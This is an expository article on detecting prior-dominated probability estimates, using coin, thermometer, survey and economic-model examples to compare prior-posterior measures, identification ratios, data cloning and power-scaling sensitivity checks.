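# Detecting Prior-Dominated Answers: Prior Perturbation, Ensemble Disagreement and Uncertainty Decomposition

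## What is a prior-dominated answer?

A prior-dominated answer is a probability that comes mostly from a reasoner's or model's starting assumptions, because the data bear little on the question. If a forecasting program gives an event a probability of 0.95, that number looks the same whether it is based on a thousand observations or none. In small statistical models, a person writes down the starting assumptions, so anyone can change them and see how the answer changes. This is much harder in a large neural network, where nobody writes the assumptions down.

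### A coin with a Beta prior

Suppose a coin lands heads with some fixed probability θ, its bias, which nobody knows. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a *prior*: a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, chosen before seeing any tosses. The *likelihood* is how probable each value of θ makes the tosses that then come up. For k heads in n tosses it is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the *posterior*. This is Bayes' rule:

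p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The usual prior for a coin is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). It is convenient because the posterior is again a Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of that posterior:

P(heads next) = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

So a and b act like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every bias is equally likely, and it weighs as much as two tosses. Beta(2, 8) weighs as much as ten tosses, two of which came up heads. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) rewrite the formula as a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed frequency, k/n, where the prior mean has weight (a + b)/(a + b + n). That weight is 100% before any tosses and, with a flat prior, falls to 0.2% after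 a thousand.

### Five reference cases

The table below gives five answers under the original prior and again under Beta(2, 8). Nobody has ever tossed the second coin, and the reasoner treats it as unrelated to the first.

| Case | Evidence about the coin | Original prior | Prior's weight | Answer | Answer under Beta(2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 heads in 1,000 tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
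| 2 | 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 head in 2 tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Second coin, no tosses | Beta(1, 1) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Second coin, no tosses | Beta(95, 5) | 100% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

For 900 heads in 1,000 flips, the answer changes from 901/1,002 to 902/1,010, and for one head in two flips, it changes from 2/4 to 3/12.

Three of the original answers are exactly 0.50 but otherwise have little in common. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, 0.50 is a well-supported estimate, and the new prior moves it by 0.003. For the untossed coin, 0.50 is just the midpoint of a flat prior. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. Both give 0.50 under a flat prior, but one more head raises the first answer to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

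The 0.95 is more likely to mislead, because people tend to read a number near 0 or 1 as a sign of knowledge, but this one rests on a hundred imaginary tosses. An alarm that went off only for answers near one half would miss it and wrongly flag the coin with 500 heads in 1,000.

An answer is prior-dominated if it would change substantially under another *reasonable* prior, because the data bear little on it. The prior must be reasonable because a strong enough prior can change any answer. For example, a Beta(1, 99,999) prior on a coin's probability of heads gives an estimate of 0.009 even after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. Nobody has grounds for holding that prior about an ordinary coin, so the change it causes doesn't count against the original answer. No formula settles what is reasonable, so two analysts can disagree about whether an answer is prior-dominated.

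A prior-dominated answer can still be right. If the second coin came from a magician's shop where nearly every coin lands heads, Beta(95, 5) might be an excellent prior. But checking the answer would then mean checking the shop, and someone who thinks the 0.95 came from recorded tosses won't think to do that.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

The coin with one head in two tosses and the coin with none both fail the change of prior. They need different remedies.

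For the coin with two tosses, more tossing is enough. If it keeps landing heads half the time, then after 20 tosses the two priors give 0.50 and 0.40, and after 200 they give 0.50 and 0.49. This is the general pattern under standard conditions. As Sosa and colleagues explain, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, provided that the prior is continuous and gives some weight to the region around the true value. (A prior that rules out the truth from the start never recovers.)

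Now toss the first coin a million more times. The answer for the second coin stays at 0.95 under one prior and 0.20 under the other, because n in its formula is still zero. With data of that kind, the second coin's bias is an *unidentified question*: one on which rival hypotheses predict the available kind of data equally well, so that more data of that kind cannot settle it. Bayes' rule shows why when one writes it for two rival hypotheses:

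posterior odds = prior odds × p(data | H₁) / p(data | H₂)

If the likelihood ratio equals one for every dataset of the available kind, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, no matter how much of that data the reasoner collects.

Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, apply the same idea to scientific models, calling a model unidentifiable for an experiment if two different parameter values lead to the same distribution of observations. They ask separately whether unlimited, noise-free data could determine a parameter and whether finite, noisy data can determine it well enough. The coin with two tosses has only the second problem, because unlimited tosses would determine its bias.

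Questions can also be unidentified in models that fit their data perfectly. In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, Alsammani (2026) gives the example of a quantity x that decays at a rate equal to the product of two parameters, p and q, so that x(t) = x(0) e^(−pqt). Measurements of x can determine the product but cannot distinguish p = 2, q = 3 from p = 6, q = 1, since both give a rate of 6 and an identical curve. A reasoner who starts with odds of nine to one for either pair over the other will therefore have the same odds after seeing the data. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) explains geometrically that the posterior concentrates on an extended surface (here, the curve pq = 6) rather than a point, and that the prior along that surface continues to affect the answer even as more data arrive.

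The decay example differs from the untossed coin in two ways. First, the measurements exclude every pair whose product is not 6, which may shift beliefs about p considerably. A belief can therefore change a lot and still depend on the prior for what the data leave open. Second, whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the question. All the surviving pairs predict the same future course of x, but if an intervention lowers p by one, the first pair predicts a new rate of 3 and the second predicts 5. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that were unidentifiable and unimportant in the training conditions can become critical when someone uses the model elsewhere. Sampling x more often would not help distinguish the pairs, but measuring p by some other route would.

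In a medical trial, each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so no amount of data shows how a patient's outcome with the drug correlates with the same patient's outcome without it. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), a critical review, points out that unless the rest of the model constrains this correlation, its posterior is the same as its prior, and estimates of the drug's effect on the particular patients in the study are then also sensitive to the prior. The review also describes a disagreement over whether to call such a parameter identifiable. Paul Gustafson calls a parameter weakly identifiable if its posterior depends crucially on the prior even with large samples, and he treats identifiability as a matter of degree. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that every parameter is identifiable in a Bayesian analysis, because a proper prior always yields a proper posterior.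 That is true, but Gustafson's definition is more useful here because a proper posterior can still be a copy of the prior.

### Where a neural network's prior sits

A neural network computes its answers from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit a body of examples. Nobody specifies a prior such as Beta(1, 1) for the network, but something still has to act as one. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a network with more weights than data points has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training data exactly and disagree everywhere else. Nothing in the data selects among these settings, so other factors do, and together they make up the network's *implicit prior*. The paper concludes that hand-built models and neural networks both depend on priors, but differ in whether anyone has declared them.

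One component of a neural network's prior is its architecture, the pattern in which its units connect, because it makes some functions easy to represent and others hard. The random starting weights (the initialisation) and the training procedure are also part of the prior, because together they determine where the search begins and which of the many good fits it reaches.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's starting weights still affect it after training. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the overall size of the random starting weights. With stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, at a low learning rate and with 128 images per step, every version fitted more than 99.5% of its training images, but accuracy on new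 images ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left that gap essentially unchanged. Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, cut the gap to 4.3 points, and well-tuned stochastic gradient descent closed it.

The better recipes still have a prior. A procedure that produces equally accurate networks from every starting point still selects among the possible fits, but the selection no longer depends on the size of the starting weights. Those equally accurate networks may still give different answers on a given image.

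The remaining component is the training data, which are evidence for the questions they bear on. For other questions, their mix still shapes the answer and acts as a prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked several open language models about a coin flip in 50 different wordings, without showing them any tosses. Every model leaned towards heads, though the training data held no record of this particular coin. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing them actual tosses worked better. Three tosses improved the answers noticeably, though a hundred did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors and little of it to bad updating.

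It can be hard to infer a model's implicit prior from its behaviour. *BayesBench* (2026) compared language models' predictions, coin toss by coin toss, with those of a reasoner who starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.50, as they would under a strong prior for fair coins. Larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. This could come from an implicit prior favouring biased coins or from giving each toss too much weight, and it is hard to tell which from the predictions alone.

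### Why the number is not enough

Prior-dominated answers matter most where people act on the probability alone. For example, a safety check might block any action with more than a 10% estimated chance of harm. One action gets an estimate of 5% because 50 of 1,000 similar actions did harm. Another gets 5% because the prior was Beta(5, 95) and nobody has tried anything like it. The check allows both. If the prior were Beta(2, 8) instead, the first estimate would still be about 5%, but the second would be 20% and the check would block that action.

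A correctly computed posterior can still be prior-dominated, so reporting it honestly does not remove the problem. This matters for systems designed to report posterior probabilities, such as the Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) acknowledges that the posterior can be mistaken when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and includes agents' intentions among the things that a predictor can only infer because nobody can observe them.

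Several kinds of test are meant to recover what the number leaves out. The simplest compares beliefs before and after the evidence. Prior perturbation changes the prior and measures how far the answer moves, traditionally by refitting the model under alternative priors, as ArviZ's *Prior and likelihood sensitivity checks* describes. Uncertainty decomposition separates uncertainty about which hypothesis is true from the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the true hypothesis. Ensemble methods train several networks, with different random seeds or on different data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the evidence did not settle the question. Evidence perturbation adds new observations and measures how far the answer shifts. Li and colleagues use this method to estimate how many observations a belief is equivalent to.

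## Does it help to compare beliefs before and after the evidence?

If the data carry little information about a question, the posterior should be close to the prior, so the simplest test measures the distance between the two distributions. It flags the untossed coin, because a reasoner who starts with Beta(95, 5) also ends with Beta(95, 5). But it also flags some well-supported answers and, worse, misses some that depend heavily on the prior.

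### Three measures of change

The quickest measure is *shrinkage*, the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove:

shrinkage = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A shrinkage of zero means the posterior is as wide as the prior, and a shrinkage near one means it is far narrower. *Simulation-based inference of developmental EEG maturation with the spectral graph model* uses this formula to check a model of brain rhythms.

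Another measure is the *overlap*, the area that lies under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min[p(θ), p(θ | data)] dθ

The overlap between the prior and posterior distributions is 100% when their curves coincide. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis* applies a guideline from Gimenez and colleagues, under which a parameter is weakly identifiable if the overlap is above 35%.

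The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from prior to posterior is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

divergence = ∫ p(θ | data) log[p(θ | data) / p(θ)] dθ

The divergence between the prior and the posterior is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It grows when the posterior moves away from the prior or narrows, whereas shrinkage measures only the narrowing.

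The table applies all three to three coins and to another quantity, θ₁, explained below. N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The last column gives the estimate under the original prior and then under a different prior, which is Beta(2, 8) for the coins and N(0, 3) for θ₁.

| Evidence | Prior | Posterior | Shrinkage | Overlap | Divergence | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
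| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(501, 501) | 0.997 | 9% | 2.73 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Beta(500, 500) | Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.50 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| No tosses | Beta(95, 5) | Beta(95, 5) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.95, 0.20 |
| θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 | N(0, 1) | N(2, 0.5) | 0.50 | 24% | 2.10 | 2, 3 |

### False alarms

In the first row, a thousand tosses leave the estimate at 0.50 but reduce the standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.016. All three measures reflect what the reasoner learned from the tosses, which a comparison of the central estimates alone would miss.

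They do less well in the second row, where the reasoner was already confident that the coin was fair. The same thousand tosses now only halve the variance. The overlap is 83%, far above the 35% guideline, and the divergence is close to zero. Yet the answer hardly depends on the prior, since a Beta(2, 8) prior with the same tosses also gives 0.50. *Ten quick tips to get you started with Bayesian statistics* warns that a large overlap may only mean, as it does here, that an informative prior agrees with the data. The 35% guideline is safer with uniform priors, which are too wide to agree closely with a large dataset.

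A false alarm of this kind leads to some extra checking. The opposite error is more serious because nobody checks an answer after it has passed.

### How a belief can move and still depend on the prior

Suppose a thermometer reads 4 degrees too high. The error is the sum of a fault in the sensor, θ₁, and a fault in the display, θ₂, and nobody can measure either fault separately. Give each an independent N(0, 1) prior. If the priors have variances v₁ and v₂, then learning that the faults sum to S gives θ₁ a normal posterior with

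mean = S × v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

variance = v₁ × v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

With both variances equal to one and S = 4, the posterior is N(2, 0.5). The belief about the sensor has moved by two prior standard deviations, and its variance has halved. The posterior's overlap with the prior is 24%, so it passes the guideline comfortably.

Now let the prior variance of θ₁ be 3, perhaps because sensors of this make are less reliable than displays. The same reading gives θ₁ a posterior mean of 3 and variance of 0.75. The measurement shows only that the faults add up to 4, so how they divide depends on the prior. The probability that the sensor is off by more than 2.5 degrees is 24% under the first prior and 72% under the second.

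The second coin in the table and the sensor fault both have a shrinkage of 0.50, although the coin's answer is well supported and the sensor's is prior-dominated. By overlap and divergence, the sensor's answer even looks better informed than the coin's. No cut-off fixes this, because one cannot tell from the size of a change whether it came from the data alone or from the data together with an assumption about how to divide the total.

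Under the first prior, the difference between the faults, θ₁ − θ₂, has the distribution N(0, 2) both before and after the measurement. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as a general drawback of analysing such models: a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but for some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical. These quantities can be hard to find. Under the second prior, the difference does change (its mean goes from 0 to 2), but the distribution of θ₁ − 3θ₂ stays the same.

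One partial remedy is to look at the parameters jointly. After the measurement, θ₁ and θ₂ have a correlation of −1, since any increase in one requires an equal decrease in the other. The EEG study treats such strong dependence as a warning of non-identifiability, even when each parameter's own distribution has narrowed.

### Koop, Pesaran and Smith's two indicators

Economists encountered this problem in dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe a whole economy through the decisions of households, firms and a central bank. Many judged whether the data had informed a parameter by plotting its prior against its posterior. *On identification of Bayesian DSGE models* (Koop, Pesaran and Smith, 2013) showed that the two curves can differ even when the parameter is unidentified.

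An unidentified parameter keeps its prior only if the prior treats it as independent of the identified parameters and its range of possible values does not depend on theirs. The second, untossed coin kept its prior because the reasoner treated it as unrelated to the first. If the reasoner thought both coins came from the same crooked mint, tosses of the first would change beliefs about the second through the prior. Some models meet both conditions. *Practical identifiability in the frame of nonlinear mixed effects models* checks them for a model of red blood cell production before comparing the distributions.

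In the working-paper version, *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* (2011), Koop and colleagues simulated a small economy in which shocks do not persist, so everyone's best forecast is a return to normal. The discount factor β, which measures how much people value the future, multiplies only forecasts and therefore drops out of the likelihood. Its prior variance was 1. After 100 observations its posterior variance was 0.43, because β still helps determine which parameter combinations give the economy a single stable path, and the researchers discarded the others. When the prior also tied β to an identified parameter, with a covariance of 0.9, the posterior variance fell to 0.14, a shrinkage of 0.86, even though β has no effect on the data.

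Their first indicator, which follows a suggestion of Poirier's, replaces the prior in the comparison with something fairer. Call the doubtful parameter θ₁ and the identified parameters φ. The *conditional prior* p(θ₁ | φ) is what the prior implies about θ₁ once φ is known. The analyst averages it over the posterior of φ and compares the result with the posterior of θ₁. If θ₁ is unidentified, the two are equal:

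p(θ₁ | data) = average of p(θ₁ | φ) over the posterior of φ

For the thermometer, φ is the sum of the faults. Given a sum of 4, the prior implies that θ₁ has the distribution N(2, 0.5), which is exactly the posterior. So the measurement revealed only the sum, and the split between the faults came from the prior. In the simulated economy, the two curves coincided for β and were far apart for a parameter that the data do identify.

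The comparison works only if the analyst already knows which parameters the data identify. Suppose an analyst used θ₂ in place of the sum, although θ₂ is also unidentified. Under independent priors, p(θ₁ | θ₂) is N(0, 1), which differs from N(2, 0.5), so the analyst would wrongly conclude that θ₁ is identified.

The second indicator avoids this by using *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. For an identified parameter, posterior precision eventually grows in proportion to the number of observations. For an unidentified one, it grows more slowly or stops. Suppose each reading of the thermometer's total error has independent noise with a variance of 1. Going from 10 readings to 1,000 raises the precision of the sum from 10.5 to about 1,000, but it raises the precision of θ₁ only from 1.91 to just under 2, which is the upper limit for any number of readings.

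To apply the indicator, the analyst picks plausible parameter values, simulates a long dataset from the model, and fits the model to increasingly long stretches of it. Koop and colleagues did this for a Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to expected inflation and to how far output is from its normal level. If output depends only on its own previous value, the data determine just one combination of the two coefficients of interest. When the sample grew from 10 to 10,000, the variance of the coefficient on output still fell from 0.059 to 0.009, partly because the data determine its sign. The variance of the coefficient on expected inflation barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.075. The variance of an identified parameter in the same model fell from 0.027 to 0.00009.

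They then let output depend on its last two values, which is enough to separate the coefficients in principle. When output depended strongly on the earlier value (0.6), the variance of the coefficient on expected inflation fell to 0.0004 over the same range of samples. When the dependence was very weak (0.01), the variance was still 0.070 after 10,000 observations. In the weak case, the coefficient is mathematically identified, but economists will never have enough data to estimate it precisely.

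### The Smets-Wouters model

Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published a widely used DSGE model of the American economy in 2007. They pointed to the lower variance of their posteriors as a sign that the data were informative, an inference that Koop and colleagues later showed to be unsafe. Chadha and Shibayama (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE models*, put that model through the second indicator. They simulated 10,000 periods from it, refitted it to samples of between 10 and 10,000 periods, and summarised the outcome for each parameter in an *identification ratio*:

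ratio = (n × variance with n periods) / (N × variance with N periods)

Here n is the smaller sample size and N the larger. If the variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, the ratio is 1. If the variance does not fall at all, the ratio is n/N, or 0.1 when the sample sizes are 1,000 and 10,000.

Two parameters failed outright on both simulated datasets. They describe how the sensitivity of demand to prices and to wages changes as demand changes. Each enters the model only through a coefficient it shares with another parameter, so many pairs of values fit equally well, as with the decay rate pq. The parameters governing random shocks were generally well identified. Others were only weakly identified, including the stickiness of prices and wages and the central bank's response to inflation, which had a ratio of 0.64. This matters because economists use such models to judge monetary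 policy.

Chadha and Shibayama advise against treating a ratio of one as a strict threshold, because the prior still narrows the posterior in small samples, which lowers the ratio even for identified parameters. They used 0.8 to separate weak from strong identification and say that the right figure depends on the model. The method also works badly on completely unidentified parameters, because the fitting program may be unable to find a best value, so the researcher needs to know about the worst cases in advance and fix them.

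Forcing prices and wages to be equally sticky raised the ratio for stickiness to 0.91, from 0.72 for prices and 0.60 for wages. But the improvement came from this added assumption, so if prices and wages are not equally sticky, the estimate is wrong despite the higher ratio.

An answer that passes this test can still be prior-dominated, because the test concerns what more data would do. A coin with one head in two tosses passes easily, since further tosses would determine its bias, yet its answer is prior-dominated. Similarly, the parameter in the Smets-Wouters model that governs how readily firms vary their use of capital passes with a ratio of 1.07. Its prior variance is 0.0225, and in Chadha and Shibayama's results its variance is still 0.0150 after 100 periods, which is 25 years of quarterly data. It falls to 0.0003 after 10,000 periods.

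*Land Finance and fiscal rules*, which presents a DSGE model of Hong Kong, still plots priors against posteriors to supplement formal identification tests. It takes partial overlap as support for identifiability "to some extent".

### Copying the data

Data cloning asks a similar question without simulating anything. Subhash Lele and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as a way of computing estimates for complicated models, and Lele, Nadeem and Schmuland turned it into a graphical test in *Estimability and Likelihood Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Data Cloning* (2010). The analyst copies the real dataset k times and fits the model as if k independent experiments had happened to produce identical results. This raises the likelihood to the power k:

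cloned posterior ∝ p(data | θ)^k × p(θ)

As k grows, the likelihood outweighs the prior for any identified parameter. The parameter's variance falls in proportion to 1/k, and its posterior concentrates on the value that fits the data best. If several values fit equally well, adding copies of the data cannot distinguish them, and the posterior converges to the prior restricted to those values. In the thermometer example, the variance of θ₁ would level off at 0.5.

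Sólymos (2010), in *dclone*, gives an example with the same structure. The simulated measurements vary because the objects differ and because measuring them introduces error, but the data determine only the total variance. Sólymos tracked the posterior variance along the posterior's widest direction. In a model whose parameters are all identified, using 20 copies of the data reduced this variance from 0.115 to 0.006. In the unidentified model, it was 0.03 with one copy and 1.86 with 50, and separate runs of the fitting program disagreed badly.

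Copies contain no new information, so the narrow posterior that cloning produces is never a valid answer. If we make a hundred copies of a dataset with one head in two tosses, the estimates under Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 8) priors become 0.50 and 0.49, although the real evidence is still two tosses. Cloning can show whether this kind of data could determine the quantity being estimated, but not whether there is enough of it.

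Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, fit a model with several very different priors and several numbers of copies of the data. They first check that the number of copies no longer affects the estimates, then test whether the prior still does. If it does, the parameter is not estimable from those data. They applied the test to a model of nylon production, using four priors and 500, 750 and 1,000 copies. They restricted the analysis to a region where two of the six reaction parameters have almost no effect. The estimates of those two depended on the prior (p-values of 5 × 10⁻⁹ and below). For the other four, the differences between priors were no larger than chance would produce.

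The nylon model also shows the limits of checking for correlated parameters. Plots of the parameters against each other revealed no relationship to indicate that two of them were unidentified. In another region of the model, those two were locally identified despite a correlation above 0.995.

### When the data fix an interval

For some questions, the data narrow the answer to a range but no further. Econometricians call this *partial identification*, and they call the range the *identified set*. According to Kline and Tamer (2016), this set captures all the information that the data contain about the parameter.

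If 60% of people in a very large survey say yes to a proposal, 20% say no and 20% do not reply, the share of the whole population in favour lies between 60% (if every non-respondent is against) and 80% (if every one is in favour). Surveying more people in the same way would show more exactly where the two ends are, but not where the answer lies between them. With a flat prior over the interval, the estimate is 70%. If we instead assume that contented people don't bother to reply, and so use a Beta(9, 1) prior for the share of non-respondents in favour, the estimate is 78%.

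Comparing beliefs before and after the evidence would be very reassuring here, because going from a flat prior over 0 to 100% to a flat posterior between 60% and 80% is a shrinkage of 0.96. For some purposes the reassurance is justified, since a majority is in favour under every prior. But if the proposal needs 75% to pass, the probability that it has enough support is 25% under the flat prior and 92% under the other prior. The same posterior can therefore give a well-supported answer to one question and a prior-dominated answer to another, so prior dominance has to be tested for the question asked, not just for the parameter.

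Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that in large samples the data determine the ends of the interval, while the prior still determines the posterior distribution inside it. The usual Bayesian summary, a set of the most probable values, therefore leaves out parts of the interval that the data have not ruled out. They recommend reporting the estimated interval and the prior inside it alongside that summary. Florens and Simoni (2021) put the prior and posterior on the interval itself, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution within it.

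### What the tests require

All of these methods need an explicit model. Shrinkage, overlap and divergence compare a stated prior with a posterior. The conditional-prior comparison also needs a list of identified parameters, and the identification ratio and data cloning require fitting the model repeatedly. This is feasible for an economic model with a few dozen interpretable parameters.

A large neural network usually has no written prior over its weights, and even when researchers supply one, they can learn little about any particular answer from a weight whose distribution fails to narrow. Training for more passes over the same examples is roughly like cloning the data. But if the starting weights still have an effect after many passes, as they did in the image classifier of Das and colleagues, the examples may not determine the answer, or the training procedure may have got stuck. When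 someone can refit a model with little compute, changing the prior directly and checking whether the answer changes is often simpler, as with the switch from N(0, 1) to N(0, 3) in the thermometer example.

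## What does changing the prior reveal when the prior is explicit?

In the thermometer example, one line of algebra gave the answer under a new prior. Most models have no such formula, so statisticians approximate the posterior with thousands of random draws from it, and they have to produce new draws each time they change the prior.

According to *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models* (Roos, Martins and colleagues, 2013), analysts usually rerun the model a few times with ad hoc changes to the prior and call the answer robust if the results look similar. This can take a very long time, and there are no rules about which changes to try or how large a difference matters.

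### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a standard change that needs no refitting. They raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to one:

posterior with scaled prior ∝ p(θ)^α × p(data | θ)

posterior with scaled likelihood ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)^α

Raising the prior or the likelihood to a power α strengthens it when α is above one and weakens it when α is below one. For a normal prior, α multiplies the precision, so squaring the prior doubles its precision. Raising the likelihood to a power is like changing the number of observations. Data cloning does this with a very large α.

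Suppose the prior for a quantity is N(0, 1), each measurement has noise with a variance of 1, and n measurements average 2. If the prior is raised to the power α, the estimate is 2n / (n + α). Squaring the prior (changing α from 1 to 2) moves the estimate from 1.00 to 0.67 with one measurement, but only from 1.98 to 1.96 with a hundred.

To avoid refitting, Kallioinen and colleagues reuse the draws they already have and give each one a weight, a technique called importance sampling. The weight is the ratio of the new posterior to the old one at that draw. The likelihood appears in both and cancels:

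weight = p(θ)^α p(data | θ) / [p(θ) p(data | θ)] = p(θ)^(α − 1)

So the computer only has to evaluate the prior at each draw. In the example with one measurement and α = 2, a draw at θ = 2 gets 14% as much weight as a draw at θ = 0, and the weighted average of many draws is 0.67.

Reweighting works only if the old draws cover the region of the new posterior. If the new prior were N(5, 1), half of the new posterior would lie above 3.5, where only about one in 5,000 of the old draws fall. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) recommends reporting the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same accuracy. Squaring the N(0, 1) prior reduces the effective sample size of 4,000 draws to about 3,200. Kallioinen and colleagues keep α near one for this reason, and smooth the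 largest weights with a method that also flags unreliable estimates.

The next step is to measure how far the posterior has moved. If P and Q are the cumulative distributions before and after scaling, the distance between them is

distance = √{ ∫ [P log₂(2P / (P + Q)) + Q log₂(2Q / (P + Q))] dθ / ∫ (P + Q) dθ }

The cumulative Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1. The *sensitivity* is the rate at which this distance grows as log₂ α moves away from zero, averaged over the two directions. Kallioinen and colleagues treat 0.05 as a reasonable threshold. For a standard normal posterior, this corresponds to doubling α and seeing the mean shift by about 0.3 standard deviations or the standard deviation change by a factor of about 0.3. They expect analysts to adjust the threshold to what matters in their own problem.

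### Reading the two sensitivities together

Low prior sensitivity is reassuring only if likelihood sensitivity is high, because scaling the likelihood should change a posterior that depends on the data. Kallioinen and colleagues implemented the method in the R package priorsense, whose documentation describes two warning messages.

| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Usual reading | Message |
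|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate | None |
| High | Low | The prior dominates | "strong prior / weak likelihood" |
| High | High | Both matter and may disagree | "prior-data conflict" |
| Low | Low | Not covered by the method | None |

"Strong prior / weak likelihood" comes closest of these to identifying prior-dominated answers. It can appear because the data contain almost no information or because the prior is so narrow that it outweighs any reasonable data. A weaker prior helps only in the second case.

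The single measurement of 2 would probably get the other message. Squaring the prior lowers the estimate to 0.67 and squaring the likelihood raises it to 1.33, each a shift of almost half a posterior standard deviation. The answer therefore depends substantially on the prior, but "conflict" is a strong word for this, since a measurement of 2 isn't very surprising under that prior.

One case study uses 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes. The model predicts whether a note is counterfeit from six measurements, such as its length and the width of its margins. All six coefficients had a prior sensitivity between 0.07 and 0.25, which is above the threshold. Four of them also had a likelihood sensitivity of 0.04 or less, so their diagnosis is "strong prior / weak likelihood".

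This sensitivity to the prior arises because the model can classify all 200 notes in the dataset perfectly. When a combination of measurements separates the two groups completely, larger coefficients always improve the fit, so only the prior limits their size. Kallioinen and colleagues note that the sensitivity will remain whichever prior the analyst chooses. A new note that closely resembles one group would get much the same classification under any of these priors, but the probability for a note between the groups could vary a lot.

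In another case study, the model predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, and every coefficient has an N(0, 1) prior. The coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient's prior sensitivity exceeded 0.03, although both the prior and the estimates looked harmless. Wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so a one-centimetre difference at the wrist can correspond to a much larger difference in body fat, and the prior was too narrow to allow for it. After the researchers scaled each prior to its measurement, the wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

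The researchers warn against adjusting priors until the messages disappear. They changed this prior because they had chosen it carelessly. If it had reflected real knowledge about wrists, they would have intended its influence, and changing it in response to the message might have been a mistake.

They also recommend testing predictions when the parameters have no clear meaning. After they widened one prior in a model of head acceleration in a simulated motorcycle crash, the predictions were no longer sensitive to the prior, but all four of the model's parameters still were.

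Power-scaling can also show which individuals' estimates rest on little data. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) applied it to a model of aggressive episodes among young psychiatric inpatients with autism. When the model estimated each patient separately, the estimates for patients with few or no episodes were highly sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood.

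The software is now easy to use. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2026) report in *priorsense* that the package works directly with four widely used Bayesian modelling programs (brms, Stan, JAGS and NIMBLE) and that users have downloaded it tens of thousands of times. ArviZ offers similar diagnostics in Python. The package manual, CRAN's *priorsense* (2026), accompanies a September 30 release.

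### What power-scaling misses

The table below applies power-scaling to some examples from earlier sections. Each cell gives an estimate, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Evidence and prior | Original | Prior squared | Likelihood squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement of 2, N(0, 1) | 1.00 (0.71) | 0.67 (0.58) | 1.33 (0.58) |
| 100 measurements averaging 2, N(0, 1) | 1.98 (0.10) | 1.96 (0.10) | 1.99 (0.07) |
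| Thermometer's sensor fault, N(0, 1) for each fault | 2.00 (0.71) | 2.00 (0.50) | 2.00 (0.71) |
| Untossed coin, Beta(95, 5) | 0.950 (0.022) | 0.955 (0.015) | 0.950 (0.022) |
| Untossed coin, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.50 (0.29) |

Power-scaling detects the prior's influence on the sensor fault, which the comparison of beliefs before and after the evidence missed. Squaring the priors narrows the posterior, while squaring the likelihood leaves it unchanged. The estimate stays at exactly 2 because scaling both priors by the same power keeps their variances equal, so the total still divides evenly. An analyst who tracked only the estimate would therefore miss the prior's influence.

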